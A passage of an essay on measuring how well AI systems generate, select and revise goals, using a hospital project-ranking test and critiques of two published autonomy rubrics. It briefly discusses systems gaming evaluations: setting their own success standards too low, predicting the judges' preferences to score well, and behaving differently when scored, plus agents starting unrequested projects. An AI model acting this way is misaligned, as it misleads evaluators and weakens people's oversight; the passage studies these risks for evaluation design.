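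The score is also unreliable when all the projects on a list have nearly the same value, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the panel's values can change the score enormously. Testers should decide in advance on a minimum gap between the best value and the mean, and exclude lists that fall below it.

### Goals that were not on the list

The same method can score goals that the system invents. The tester withholds the hospital's list and asks the system to propose a project and a way to tell whether the project has succeeded. The executor carries out this project and the five on the list, and the panels value all six without knowing where each came from.

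The mean and the best value still come from the hospital's list. Suppose the system proposes telling patients what will happen next while they wait for test results. If patients value the finished project at 10, it scores (10 − 5) ÷ (9 − 5), or 1.25, which is above 1 because they prefer it to everything on the list. If managers value it at 6, it scores only 0.09 based on their ratings. A score of zero means the project is as good as the average one people proposed, so the score is easier to interpret than a count of new ideas.

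A system that proposes one excellent project may have thought of several and chosen well, or may have had only one idea. Asking for five proposals and a ranking lets an evaluation score goal generation and goal selection separately. The average value of the proposals measures generation, and the value of the top-ranked proposal compared with that average measures selection.

Testers could also measure how well a system revises its goals by giving it news partway through. A system that had chosen to find billing errors should probably drop that goal if it learns that the hospital's new accounting software already finds them. Testers should give other systems irrelevant news, such as a change to the hospital's logo, and check that they keep their goal. Without this comparison, a system that changed its goal after every message would seem good at revising goals.

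These tests don't depend on past choices the way IdeaTaste does, since a project can score well even if nobody else thought of it. But they still depend on the panel, whose members may undervalue an invention they can't understand.

### High scores without good judgement

A system that sets its own standard of success can set it too low. A hospital assistant might adopt the goal of reducing missed appointments and count itself successful after sending one reminder. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with reward functions that heavily rewarded avoiding thirst. The simulated animals scored well by that measure but rarely ate. GPT-5 did something similar with its one easy potion recipe. The panel should therefore judge what the project achieved, and use the system's own test of success only to check whether the system understood its goal.

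It is harder to prevent a system from imitating the judge. The managers have their preferences before the system makes its choice, so a system could score 1 every time just by predicting them. That is goal inference, even though the task looks like goal selection. Such a system would be a useful adviser to managers, but its score would not show that it could recognise a worthwhile project they had undervalued.

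Asking the panel again after a year of using the results could reduce this problem. A system that chose clearer letters as its goal would then get credit if managers found that the letters prevented more trouble than they had expected. The system would still be predicting the managers' opinions, but those opinions would be better informed. Using AI models as judges makes imitation easier, especially if the judge and the tested system come from the same developer and share its training data.

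Testing can also favour goals with quick, measurable results. If the panel sees each project after three months, a project that pays off in three years may look worthless. For example, if Singh and colleagues had stopped their experiment with empty boxes halfway through, all 54,000 reward functions would have had a fitness of zero, including the one that prepared the animal best.

Longer tests help but cost more. A tester could instead ask the panel to estimate the projects' future benefits, then check some of the estimates later. Until then, the scores for those projects would be based on opinion, so the tester should report them separately from scores based on results.

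### Existing rubrics

Two published rubrics mention goal generation, but neither scores whether a goal is worth having. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes six levels of "goal complexity". At the lowest level, an agent has no goal, and the middle levels cover breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them. At the top level, an agent can also generate its own goals "in an unbounded way" and interpret unclear objectives.

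The top level thus combines goal generation with goal inference and requires all the skills from the lower levels. A system that proposed excellent research problems but could not carry out a complicated plan would not reach it. The scale measures a goal's complexity, not its value, so an elaborate plan to memorise every telephone directory could rank above a simple decision to call an ambulance.

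*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) presents the Functional Intentionality Test, which measures how far a system behaves as though it had intentions. The test scores five qualities from 0 to 4: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five.

Volition comes closest to goal generation. A system gets 0 if it acts only when prompted and 3 if it independently starts multi-step plans, whether or not they are worth starting. Volition also has little effect on the overall score. A system with 0 for volition and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, which puts it in the second-highest band. Chiappetta and Mahari associate the top two bands with "self-directed goal pursuit", although this system would act only when prompted.

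The score for purpose is higher for systems that keep returning to their original objective, which makes sense when someone is trying to mislead them. But the test has no separate score for dropping a goal for a good reason, so it can't distinguish wise commitment from stubbornness.

These weaknesses matter less for the test's intended purpose, which is to identify systems that need closer supervision. Knowing how much a system does on its own initiative is useful for that, even if its projects are pointless. Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal that still needs validation, and warn that systems might behave differently when someone is scoring them.

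### Would the score encourage autonomy?

Developers often train AI systems to do better on published tests, so a test that rewards systems for inventing goals might lead developers to build agents that start projects nobody asked for. Such agents could be harder to predict or correct. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless a system is reliably aligned and has tightly limited abilities and effects. Chiappetta and Mahari similarly want developers to keep most systems well below the top level of their scale.

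The best reply is that recommending a goal differs from having the authority to pursue it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Lassiter and Bent report an argument that developers can design a system's autonomy independently of its capability. They also describe an OECD scale whose lowest level lets a system make recommendations but leaves every decision to a person. The hospital test fits this level because the system only ranks or proposes projects.

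This reply has limits, because advice can be powerful. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of how much an agent can affect the world, an agent with comprehensive influence that acts only through people scores 4 out of 5, the same as one with intermediate direct control over physical objects. If the hospital always funds the top-ranked project, the system has in effect chosen it. A later developer could also give a model that ranks goals well the tools to act on them.

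The reply therefore supports testing how well systems rank goals for people, but not rewarding them for acting without permission. Training a model to score highly on volition would encourage the behaviour described in the safety objection. Evaluators could pair any score for choosing goals with a separate check that the system waits for approval, as ForesightSafety-SAGE does, and not let a high score on one offset a failure on the other.

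OpenAI's policy makes a similar distinction. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* revised the company's public description of how its models should behave. Models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them." OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

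A model could follow this policy and still be very good at suggesting goals. Newsroom America lists human agency among the Spec's five values, which means that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A well-explained ranking could do that, as long as the hospital's managers remained free to reject it.

Even with the policy, an evaluation needs more than one panel. If the managers are the model's users, faithfulness to their intent favours finding billing errors. But care is also a value in the Spec, and it includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. The patients would much rather have clearer letters. Separate scores from managers and patients would show how a model balances these values when it makes a recommendation.
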